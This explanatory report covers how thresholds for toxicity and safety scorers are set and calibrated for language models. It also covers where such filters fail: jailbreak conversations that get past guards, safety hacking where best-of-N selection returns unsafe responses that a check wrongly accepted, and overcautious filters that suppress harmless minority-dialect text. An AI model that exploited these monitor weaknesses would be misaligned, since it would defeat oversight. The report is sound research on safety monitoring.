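Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for such a standalone tool as a reason, and offers no direct help with moving to another service. After that date, nobody will be able to check a published score or score a new text on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets.

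The archive lets researchers compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts. They could, for instance, find the threshold at which the new classifier flags the same share of texts as Perspective did at 0.5, although this would carry over some of Perspective's errors. The archive helps less with the methods in this report, because every new decoding method produces new text that Perspective will never score.

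The replacements have similar problems. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but its address always points to the latest model, so scores can again change while the threshold stays the same. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released and reflects the same idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions. They also want a successor's score to reflect how much people agree about a text. On such a scale, a threshold of 0.3 could mean that the system acts once three in ten readers object.

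### Asking a judge which scores are acceptable

An operator can also find out what a score means by showing scored texts to a judge. In a small experiment in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the paper behind SITAlign, the language model Zephyr-7B-β answered prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, and a reward model scored the responses between −36 and 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins, put 20 responses in each, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. The share it judged harmless rose with the score, and was over 90 percent for responses at −12 or above. The researchers concluded that a system can treat −12 as good enough and otherwise optimize for helpfulness.

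Choosing the threshold this way gives it a meaning that 0.5 on Perspective never had, and takes very little work. The researchers call this "not particularly challenging" and suggest refining the threshold with human feedback where available. But two bins of 20 responses are a small sample. If 37 of the 40 responses were harmless, the true share of harmless responses could be from about 80 to 97 percent.

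The experiment also doesn't measure how many harmless responses score below −12 and would be lost, which is what an operator most needs to know about the threshold's drawbacks. It measures only how many responses above −12 are harmless. The missing figure is hard to work out afterwards because the experiment uses equal bins, while real responses are not spread evenly over the scale. The −12 threshold also applies only to one reward model, because reward scores have no natural zero.

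### A bound on false alarms

Value-filtered decoding forbids tokens whose safety value, V, is below a threshold c. Einbinder and colleagues first consider how often this filter intervenes unnecessarily, meaning that V falls below c at some point in a response that the base model would have ended harmlessly. If the values are exact, this frequency has an upper limit that depends only on c and on how often the base model is safe.

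Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the base model's response to it is harmless. At each token, compute

S = [(1 − V) / V] ÷ [(1 − p) / p].

S is the current odds of a harmful ending divided by the odds at the start, so it begins at 1. By Bayes' rule, S also equals the probability of the text so far among harmful responses divided by its probability among harmless ones.

Among responses that end up harmless, S is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. In the running example, "People from that town are" has p = 0.72. S becomes 0.05 after "friendly", 1.10 after "loud" and 23.1 after "disgusting". Harmless responses continue with these words 68, 29 and 3 percent of the time, and the average of S weighted by these frequencies is 1, allowing for rounding.

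Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits the chance of a large win in a fair game. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 euro, never goes into debt, and stops on reaching 20. Since the game is fair, the gambler leaves with 1 euro on average, so the chance of reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. In general, the chance of ever reaching *a* euros is at most 1/*a*.

V falls below c exactly when S rises above [(1 − c) / c] × [p / (1 − p)]. The chance of a false alarm on a harmless response to this prompt is therefore at most

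[c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p].

To cover all prompts, average this over the harmless responses. A prompt with a high p produces more of them, so each prompt counts in proportion to its p. Multiplying (1 − p)/p by p leaves 1 − p, and the average becomes the overall unsafe rate divided by the overall safe rate:

share of harmless responses disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × (unsafe rate / safe rate).

On HH-RLHF, 84 percent of the base model's responses were harmless. With c = 0.3, the limit is 0.43 × 0.19, or about 8 percent. The table compares this with a base model that is safe 99 percent of the time.

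| Threshold c | Limit on false alarms, 84% safe | Limit on false alarms, 99% safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1.0% |
| 0.7 | 44% | 2.4% |

The same threshold adds about one-nineteenth as much overhead for the safer model. An operator whose users rarely ask for anything dangerous can therefore set a much higher threshold than these test datasets suggest.

### Calibrating a learned score

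A real system can only estimate V, and the proof does not hold for estimates. If a scorer's values are always 0.15 too low, a threshold of 0.3 acts like a true threshold of 0.45, and the limit on HH-RLHF rises from 8 to 16 percent. Random errors also add false alarms, because the filter checks the score at every token.

Conformal calibration restores control by measuring false alarms directly. Einbinder and colleagues let the base model write responses without intervention, keep the harmless ones, and record the lowest score that each response reached. The filter would have disturbed a response if its lowest score was below c. With n harmless responses and a target rate α, they choose the highest c for which at most

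⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1

of the lowest scores are below c, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

With 860 harmless responses and a target false alarm rate of 5 percent, at most 42 of the responses may have a lowest score below the threshold c, so c is the 43rd lowest of these scores. A new harmless response can be disturbed only if its lowest score ranks among the bottom 43 of all 861. If it comes from the same source as the others, each rank is equally likely, so the chance of ranking there is 43/861, or just under 5 percent. In the experiments, the false alarm rate followed the target closely.

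The argument holds for a scorer of any quality. Even a scorer that assigned random numbers would meet the 5 percent target, but it would catch only 5 percent of harmful responses. A better scorer allows a higher threshold at the same rate of false alarms. Calibration only lets the operator see what a threshold sacrifices. On HH-RLHF the sacrifice was large, because a 5 percent target left the filter no safer than the base model.

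An ordinary threshold tuned on test data is less reliable than one set by conformal calibration. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) found this with classifiers for phishing and spam email. It compared thresholds tuned on a mixed validation set with thresholds conformally calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails, aiming in both cases for false alarms on 1 percent of legitimate emails.

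| Classifier | False alarms, tuned | False alarms, conformal | Bad emails caught, tuned | Bad emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The two general-purpose language models gave only 10 or 11 different scores across the test, compared with 1,176 for BERT. A threshold can only fall between two of those scores, so the next stricter setting may remove far more text than the operator wants. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o at a higher temperature produced finer scores, and the calibrated threshold then caught 73 percent of the bad emails with 0.5 percent false alarms. Operators who ask a chatbot to rate text from 0 to 1 will probably have the same problem.

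### Limiting misses instead

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reverses the guarantee by calibrating on harmful examples, so that it limits the share of attacks that succeed. It scores the conversation after each response, before the user sees that response, and ends the conversation if the score falls to the threshold. The calibration data are n malicious conversations in which someone tries to get around the model's safety training, each labelled with the point where the model first gives in. The threshold is the lowest one that stops at least (n + 1)γ of these conversations in time. A new attack then fails with probability at least γ.

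Harmful conversations are harder to collect than harmless ones, so it matters how few are enough. The guarantee held with as few as 15 conversations, and the results with 60 were very close to those with 416. But a small sample limits how high the target can be set. With 15 conversations and a target of γ = 0.9, the system has to stop at least 14.4 of them, which means all 15. If the target is above 15/16, or about 94 percent, no ordinary threshold is strict enough, and the system can meet it only by refusing everything.

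As that extreme case shows, the guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the system will end. Zhang and colleagues measured this trade-off by fixing the rate of false refusals at 5 percent and choosing the best combination of scores for each dataset. When other language models generated the attacks, between 3 and 13 percent succeeded. When people wrote them, 20 percent succeeded against an ordinary model and 47 percent against one instructed to comply. An operator who promised to stop 90 percent of human attacks would have to refuse many more than 5 percent of harmless conversations.

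A single threshold can be calibrated to limit either false alarms or misses, but it meets both targets only if the scorer separates harmful from harmless text well enough. Limiting misses makes sense where one failure could be disastrous, as with instructions for a weapon. Limiting false alarms is better for insults and profanity, where a miss does less damage and doubtful cases are common.

### When the traffic changes

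Both kinds of calibration assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration examples. For false alarms, Bista and colleagues correct for a difference by raising the limit from α to α + ε, where ε is the total variation distance between the harmless traffic and the calibration data. Suppose an operator calibrates for 1 percent false alarms, and novelists writing crime scenes later make up 3 percent of harmless use. If the system disturbed all their responses, the overall false alarm rate would rise to about 4 percent, which would still look tolerable even though the service had become useless to the novelists.

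The guarantee on misses is more fragile, because attackers look for attacks that the calibration data don't include. Zhang and colleagues calibrated their system on some attack strategies and tested it on others, and the guarantee held in most cases but not all. In principle, an entirely new strategy could succeed every time.

A new version of the scorer also invalidates the threshold, even if the traffic stays the same. Bista and colleagues therefore recommend freezing each new version, scoring a fresh set of legitimate examples with it and recalibrating the threshold before deploying it. Perspective's updates were unannounced, so an operator could not have known when to do this.

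If an operator collects the harmless examples only from responses that the system let through, each example's lowest score is above the old threshold. The new threshold will then be higher, and each recalibration will raise it further. Einbinder and colleagues avoid this by calibrating on responses that the base model wrote without a filter.

### A threshold for each category

An operator with a single score for harm must apply the same threshold to every kind of harm. A crime fiction site may accept violence but not published home addresses, while a school may want to be stricter about violence than about addresses. With separate scores for toxicity, hate, self-harm and other categories, the operator can set a threshold for each.

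However, the false alarms from these thresholds add up. Qwen3Guard has eight categories of harm for responses. If each had its own threshold with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the system could disturb up to 40 percent of harmless responses. That share would be 34 percent if the errors were independent, and 5 percent only if all eight thresholds raised false alarms on exactly the same responses.

One of the two ways Einbinder and colleagues mention to keep the total down is to divide a budget among the categories. The operator could split a total of 5 percent evenly among eight categories, at 0.625 percent each, or allow more for the harms that matter most and less for the rest. This is safe but strict, since it assumes the errors never overlap. It also needs more data, because calibrating to 0.625 percent takes at least 159 harmless examples.

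Alternatively, the operator can fix how strict the categories are relative to one another and move all the thresholds together, calibrating them on the share of harmless responses that trigger at least one. This is usually the better method, because a text that triggers a detector for insults will often trigger one for hate as well, and the combined share accounts for that overlap.

Hateful text that also contains a threat gets past the system only if both thresholds miss it. Zhang and colleagues use this when they combine two scores. If either score can end the conversation, each can keep the original target, because only one has to catch the harm. If both must agree to end it, each needs a stricter target, such as 95 percent instead of 90.

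### Strict and loose policies

People disagree about which texts belong in a category, even when every category has its own threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* handles this with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the service's policy. The operator can count controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

Few existing examples carried such a label, so the Qwen Team assigned it to texts on which models disagreed. They split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on each half, varying the proportion of safe examples so that one was inclined to call text unsafe and the other to call it safe. Each pair then classified the texts in the other half, and the team labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed. In an early experiment, doubling the share of safe examples changed the classification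 of some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. The people who assemble the training data therefore influence where the threshold falls, even before anyone chooses a numerical cutoff.

The next table shows the F1 scores of the version with 4 billion parameters on three collections of user prompts.

| Test | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.3 | 80.7 |
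| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |

The classifier is the same in both columns. The scores differ because the people who labelled the tests followed different policies, so a mode that suits one test makes many errors on another. Across all seven English prompt tests, strict mode averages 85.6 and loose mode 86.2. The reported average of 89.3 uses the better mode for each test. An operator has to choose one mode without knowing which test the real traffic resembles, so the lower averages are more realistic.

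The choice matters less for responses than for prompts. With the smallest version of Qwen3Guard, the two modes differed by at most 2.4 points on any of the seven response tests, compared with 13.9 points on Aegis prompts. Other guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, even let the operator write the policy, which the model takes as input along with the text. Hartmann and colleagues object that this leaves the definition of harm to whoever writes the policy, and that operators track its versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked those of its models.

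### Limits that users set

Individual users could also have their own thresholds. *Personalised Classifier-Guided Decoding* (Coroi, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, gives the example of a doctor who is comfortable with graphic language about a medical condition and a patient with that condition who is not. Users may also object to different kinds of content, with one ignoring profanity but objecting strongly to attacks on someone's identity, and another having the opposite preferences.

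Coroi derived personal limits from PRISM, a dataset in which more than 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses and marked the ones they accepted. For each of 1,227 users and each of six categories, such as insult and threat, the limit was the median Detoxify score of the responses that the user had accepted. During generation, a candidate token got no penalty if it kept the text within the user's limits. Above a limit, the penalty grew with

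[log(score / limit)]²,

multiplied by a weight for how much the user seemed to dislike that category. A score of twice the limit gives 0.48, and four times the limit gives 1.92.

To test the method, Coroi had Llama 3.1 8B answer PRISM prompts and compared the toxicity of each answer with that of the response the same user had accepted. Coroi scored toxicity with Perspective so that the classifier guiding generation was not also used to evaluate it. The personal limits reduced the average difference by 15 percent. They affected only about 13 percent of prompts, and on those prompts the reduction was 34 percent. Steering every response by the user's weights, without a limit, reduced the average difference by 21 percent but affected 78 percent of prompts. The reductions were largest in the categories that each user's weights emphasised, and accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by less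 than one percentage point.

The results show that a decoder can follow personal settings, but those settings may not reflect how much toxicity each user tolerates. PRISM asked people about the quality of responses in general, so someone who accepted a slightly toxic response may have liked the information in it. A median is an odd measure of tolerance, since about half of the responses that a user accepted score above it. A limit near the top of the accepted range would be closer to what the user will tolerate. The test also counts an answer as an error if it is less toxic than the accepted response, although few users would complain about that.

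### One limit or many

The strongest reason for a single limit set by the provider is that the user is often not the person at risk. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour would remove the limit if they could. A single limit is also easier to test and to explain to a regulator. Laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act place duties on the platform, whatever its users prefer.

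Calibration is another reason to use one limit for all users. To guarantee a user a false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent, a provider needs at least 19 harmless responses scored for that user, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the lowest score among them. But some people in Coroi's study had rated only two responses.

The argument for adjustable limits is that a single limit for everyone favours some users over others. In BeaverTails, crowdworkers disagreed about whether a response was safe in nearly one case in five, and a fixed threshold settles each of those cases the same way for everyone. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the people affected by toxic language should help define it, and that a measuring tool should preserve systematic disagreement between groups instead of averaging it away. For example, Perspective often flagged slurs that members of a group use among themselves,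 and those members have good reason to want a different setting.

Who should set the limit depends on whom the text could harm. Profanity, and insults that the user has asked for, mainly affect the person reading them, so that person can reasonably choose the limit. Instructions for violence, fraud or the misuse of personal data endanger others, so the provider should set a limit that users can tighten but not loosen. Businesses that build on a provider's model could have a range in between, as Qwen3Guard's two modes already allow.

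Hate speech is the hardest category to set a limit for. A historian may need to read it, but anyone can copy it from a private chat and send it to the people it attacks. A provider could let users loosen the limit for quotation and analysis while keeping it fixed for new abuse, but only if the scorer can reliably tell the two apart.

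## Whether text that stays under the limit is harmless

Keeping every response within the limit prevents harm only to the extent that the score tracks harm. Calibration can't show how closely the score does so, because calibration limits how often a filter disturbs harmless responses, and someone or something must first decide which responses are harmless.

The connection between a toxicity score and harm can be loose, as it is for Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make readers leave the discussion, but its annotators could apply the label if only one of these was true. It is also doubtful that toxic posts drive readers away, because people spent less time on social media in an experiment that removed such posts from their feeds. Another study compared Perspective's scores for congressional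 tweets with human judgements of political incivility, and the best F1 score at any threshold was 33 out of 100.

### Safety hacking

Searching for the best response can make a scorer's errors more harmful. A system might generate many candidates, discard those that a learned safety model rejects, and return the accepted one with the highest reward. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, which Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto published in August 2026, defines safety hacking as selecting a response that the safety model accepts but that is unsafe. This can happen without an attacker.

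For example, suppose half of the base model's responses to a prompt are harmless and pass the check, 1 percent are harmful but pass by mistake, and the check rejects the other 49 percent. The table shows how often the system returns a harmful response, excluding cases where the check rejects every candidate.

| Candidates | Random accepted response | Highest reward, if harmful responses score higher | Highest reward, if harmless responses score higher |
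|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 10% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 2% | 63% | practically 0 |
| 500 | 2% | 99% | practically 0 |

The safety check is equally accurate in every column. If the reward model scores harmful responses higher, perhaps because they answer a dangerous question in full, the check only has to miss one harmful candidate for the system to return a harmful response. If the reward model scores harmless responses higher, searching more candidates makes the system safer.

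Real reward models fall between these extremes, and the main theorem covers them too. Let A(t) be the probability that a single response is harmless, passes the check and has a reward above t. Let B(t) be the same probability for a harmful response. With N independent candidates, the system returns a harmful response with probability at least

(1 − A(t))^N − (1 − A(t) − B(t))^N

for every t. This is the probability that at least one harmful accepted candidate has a reward above t and no harmless one does. With A(t) = 0.1 percent, B(t) = 0.5 percent and 200 candidates, it is 52 percent.

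Among N candidates, an average of N × A(t) harmless and N × B(t) harmful ones are accepted and have rewards above t. If t can rise with N so that the harmless number shrinks to zero while the harmful number grows without limit, the probability of returning a harmful response approaches 1. This requires harmful responses to far outnumber harmless ones among the very highest rewards, which can happen even if the check's average error is low. For example, if the check wrongly accepts one response in a thousand and the reward model ranks such responses first, the chance of returning one from 3,000 candidates is 95 percent.

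The researchers first simulated the effect. Of the simulated candidates, 39 percent were harmless and accepted, and 1 percent were harmful but accepted. The harmful ones had lower true rewards than the harmless ones, but the errors in their estimated rewards were five times as large. The share of harmful responses rose from 2.3 percent with one candidate to 99.96 percent with 8,192. When the errors were equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

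The effect was much smaller with a real language model. Qwen2.5-7B generated 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from three collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 was the safety check, and a separate classifier from the HarmBench test suite labeled which accepted responses were unsafe. With a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the share of unsafe responses rose from 9.1 percent with one candidate to 13.4 percent with 256. With the same candidates and safety check but another reward model, Skywork, the share instead fell to 6.8 percent.

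With 256 candidates and either reward model, 1.6 percent of the returned responses were unsafe and were returned because the check had accepted no safe alternative. Another 11.7 percent with the Safe RLHF model, and 5.3 percent with Skywork, were unsafe responses that outscored safe ones. The Safe RLHF project rates helpfulness separately from harm, which probably explains why its reward model gave higher scores to full answers to harmful requests. An operator should therefore test how a reward model ranks the unsafe responses that the safety check misses.

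The theorem applies to complete responses drawn independently. InferenceGuard and similar systems use their scores repeatedly while building a response, which may amplify errors, but the researchers did not test this. Value-filtered decoding is less exposed to this because it normally keeps the first token that passes, not the one with the highest score. People trying to evade a safety check also look for harmful text that it wrongly accepts, so error rates on ordinary requests can understate the risk.

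### Choosing less greedily

The proposed remedy, constrained pessimistic sampling, draws from the accepted candidates at random but gives better odds to those with higher rewards. Each candidate gets the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ) / β),

where r is its reward, limited to a fixed range, and β sets how cautious the system is. The system chooses λ so that the average weight is 1. With four candidates whose rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, it picks the top one 58 percent of the time at β = 1 and 34 percent of the time at β = 4. Ordinary selection would pick it every time.

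If κ is the probability that an accepted response is harmful and R is the width of the reward range, the probability of returning a harmful response is at most

κ + √((R/β) × κ(1 − κ)),

however many candidates the system generates. With κ = 2 percent and R = 4, this limit is 30 percent at β = 1 and 16 percent at β = 4. These are loose limits, and in the simulation the actual share never exceeded 2.4 percent at β = 1.

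Constrained pessimistic sampling can't separate harmful accepted responses from safe ones, so it can't remove the safety check's errors. It can even return unsafe responses more often than picking the highest-reward candidate does, if the reward model ranks safe responses above unsafe ones. With the Skywork reward model and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe responses 8.7 percent of the time, compared with 6.8 percent for picking the highest reward.

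### When one model labels and judges

The researchers could measure safety hacking only because a second classifier checked the responses that Llama Guard had accepted. The tests of value-filtered decoding by Einbinder and colleagues had no such second check on safety, because Llama 3.1 8B both labeled the scorer's training data and classified the final responses.

This arrangement can hide two kinds of error. If the labelling model misses some kind of harm, the scorer doesn't learn to recognise it, the filter lets it through, and the judge doesn't count it. If the labelling model mistakes harmless text for harmful, the filter learns to remove that text, and the judge counts the removal as an improvement.

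Suppose that 20 of 100 responses are harmful. The judge flags 12 of them and misses 8, and it also flags 4 harmless responses. A filter trained on the judge's labels then replaces 9 of the 12 flagged harmful responses and 3 of the 4 flagged harmless ones with harmless text that the judge does not flag. The judge's count of harmful responses falls from 16 to 4, but the true number falls only from 20 to 11.

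The judge's instructions make the second kind of error likely for some texts. They require an "unsafe" verdict for any response with a slur or strong profanity, even one that quotes the word as an example or condemns it. A history lesson that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive would therefore count as unsafe. The filter would learn to avoid such explanations, which would raise its measured safety.

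Einbinder and colleagues checked the judge against their own opinions. They refined its instructions by inspecting its verdicts, and they agreed with it on 256 of a balanced sample of 280 examples, or 91 percent. That is good agreement, but it doesn't show whether the scorer has learned the same mistakes that account for the other 9 percent, which matters more here. The researchers also added random noise to the scores, but that doesn't test this either, because the judge doesn't share random errors. All four methods used the same scorer, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the absolute safety figures.

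*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes a similar problem in which one language model writes training data for another, and a judge related to the first model gives the second one inflated scores. Toxicity research had a version of this problem before language models became common judges. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective supplied training labels for methods such as DExperts and later graded their output. Developers also used Perspective to filter language models' training data. A model could therefore score better by learning Perspective's errors.

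### What human readers found

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) tested methods for reducing toxicity in a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. One method redrew whole continuations, as Cao and colleagues later did, and used a toxicity classifier to choose among them. Perspective, which had no part in that choice, scored the results, and at least three people rated each text in a sample of 300 per method.

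The human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods reduced toxicity. But after the strongest interventions, human raters judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30 percent of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

A high toxicity score is weaker evidence of toxicity when toxic text is rare, and detoxification makes it rarer. Further reductions in the score may then come from removing harmless text. Reward-Augmented Decoding, for example, already had a toxicity probability close to zero before its strongest setting lowered it further. Without human ratings, we can't tell whether readers would have noticed any improvement.

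### Text by and about minority groups

The false alarms affect some groups more than others. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied PPLM, GeDi and other methods to GPT-2 and measured the altered models' perplexity on harmless tweets. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 for tweets in mainstream American English, but by 4.3 for tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

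The researchers also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in mainstream English. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions, and the ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased GeDi's strength. Crowdworkers rated the detoxified models' continuations worse than plain GPT-2's, and the loss of quality was greater when the prompt was in African American English.

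Xu and colleagues blame the training data. Crowdworkers who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic examples name the minority groups they attack. A classifier can then learn to treat the dialect or a group's name as a sign of toxicity. The exponential formula would lower the probability of such words at every token, even in friendly sentences.

Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern after filtering training data. Models trained on the filtered data became worse at predicting every kind of text examined, but they worsened more on text about women than on text about men, and more on African American English than on mainstream English.

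Choosing among finished continuations seemed to have little effect of this kind, but Welbl and colleagues show that this measure can miss serious suppression. If a filter accepts at least a fraction ε of all texts, it can raise the average prediction loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

for a text of n tokens. Suppose a filter makes every text about some group ten times rarer and accepts 10 percent of texts overall. For a text of 100 tokens, the loss per token would rise by at most 0.023, which looks negligible even though nine in ten of these texts have disappeared.

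Human raters also found less difference between dialects than Perspective did. When the prompts were tweets in African American English, the unfiltered model had a toxicity probability of 0.72 by Perspective's scores, compared with 0.59 for mainstream English. Human raters gave the two sets of continuations almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. Each group had only 100 texts, but the result suggests that much of the difference came from Perspective's scoring.

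### Whether newer scorers have the same bias

Reward models now do much of the scoring that toxicity classifiers did in 2021. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They translated the texts into African American English using rules that speakers of the dialect had checked. Every model was less accurate at picking the better response on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

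In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a higher score to a refusal when the conversation was in mainstream English, but to a response that gave a PIN when the conversation was translated into another dialect. A system that steers by such a score could therefore protect someone's privacy in one dialect but not in another.

The evidence that reward models give lower scores because of the dialect itself is weaker. All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream version of the machine-translated responses. On 2,365 pairs written or translated by people, only 6 models clearly scored mainstream English higher, while 9 scored African American English higher. Speakers had rated one stage of the automatic translation as only moderately natural, so awkward wording may partly explain the lower scores on the machine-translated text. The human-written texts also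 had no prompts, whereas reward models normally score responses to a prompt.

A test from October 2026 covers newer moderation systems and other languages. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, in eleven languages. They used harmful messages and harmless ones that looked similar, such as an attack on women and praise of an idea that both contain the same swearword. For each system and language, they measured how often the system scored a harmful message above a harmless one, where guessing would give 50 percent.

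In 51 of the 55 combinations, the systems ranked the messages less well than an individual native speaker could judge them. This comparison favours the systems, because the speaker had to answer yes or no, while the systems' rankings were assessed without setting a threshold. One system had its highest rates of both false alarms and misses in the same language, so changing the threshold could not fix both.

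Both studies show that current scorers still make the kind of errors that caused the 2021 results. Neither study used its scorers to steer a language model, so they don't show how much minority language a current system would suppress.

### Better scorers and more context

Defenders of these methods can reply that the errors come from particular scorers and that better ones will make fewer, and there is good evidence for this. Sabadin and colleagues found that more capable systems were better at telling harmful messages from harmless ones in nine of the eleven languages. But results for Arabic and for Hindi in Latin script stayed close to chance, so the gap between the languages with the best and worst results grew.

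In a 2021 test, four classifiers classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, but correctly recognized only about 18 to 40 percent of harmless uses of slurs that a group had reclaimed. Sabadin and colleagues argue that friendly swearing was common in the training data and reclaimed slurs were not. If so, developers can correct part of the bias by collecting more examples from the communities concerned.

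Context helps people judge whether text is harmful, and it could help scorers too. In an earlier experiment that Sabadin and colleagues cite, annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they knew its likely dialect. Some harms are impossible to recognise without context. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is harmless from an older brother planning a surprise present but alarming from an unknown adult. Perspective scored short texts in isolation, whereas a scorer inside a chatbot can use the whole conversation.

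Even a conversation may not reveal who the user is or whom the text might hurt. Hartmann and colleagues want future scorers to use this information, but warn that collecting it creates privacy risks for the groups least able to bear them.

Some caution about dialect and identity is also reasonable. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no community, so it usually should not use reclaimed slurs even when members of the targeted group can. That argument doesn't justify making a model avoid the word "gay" or write worse answers to people who use African American English.
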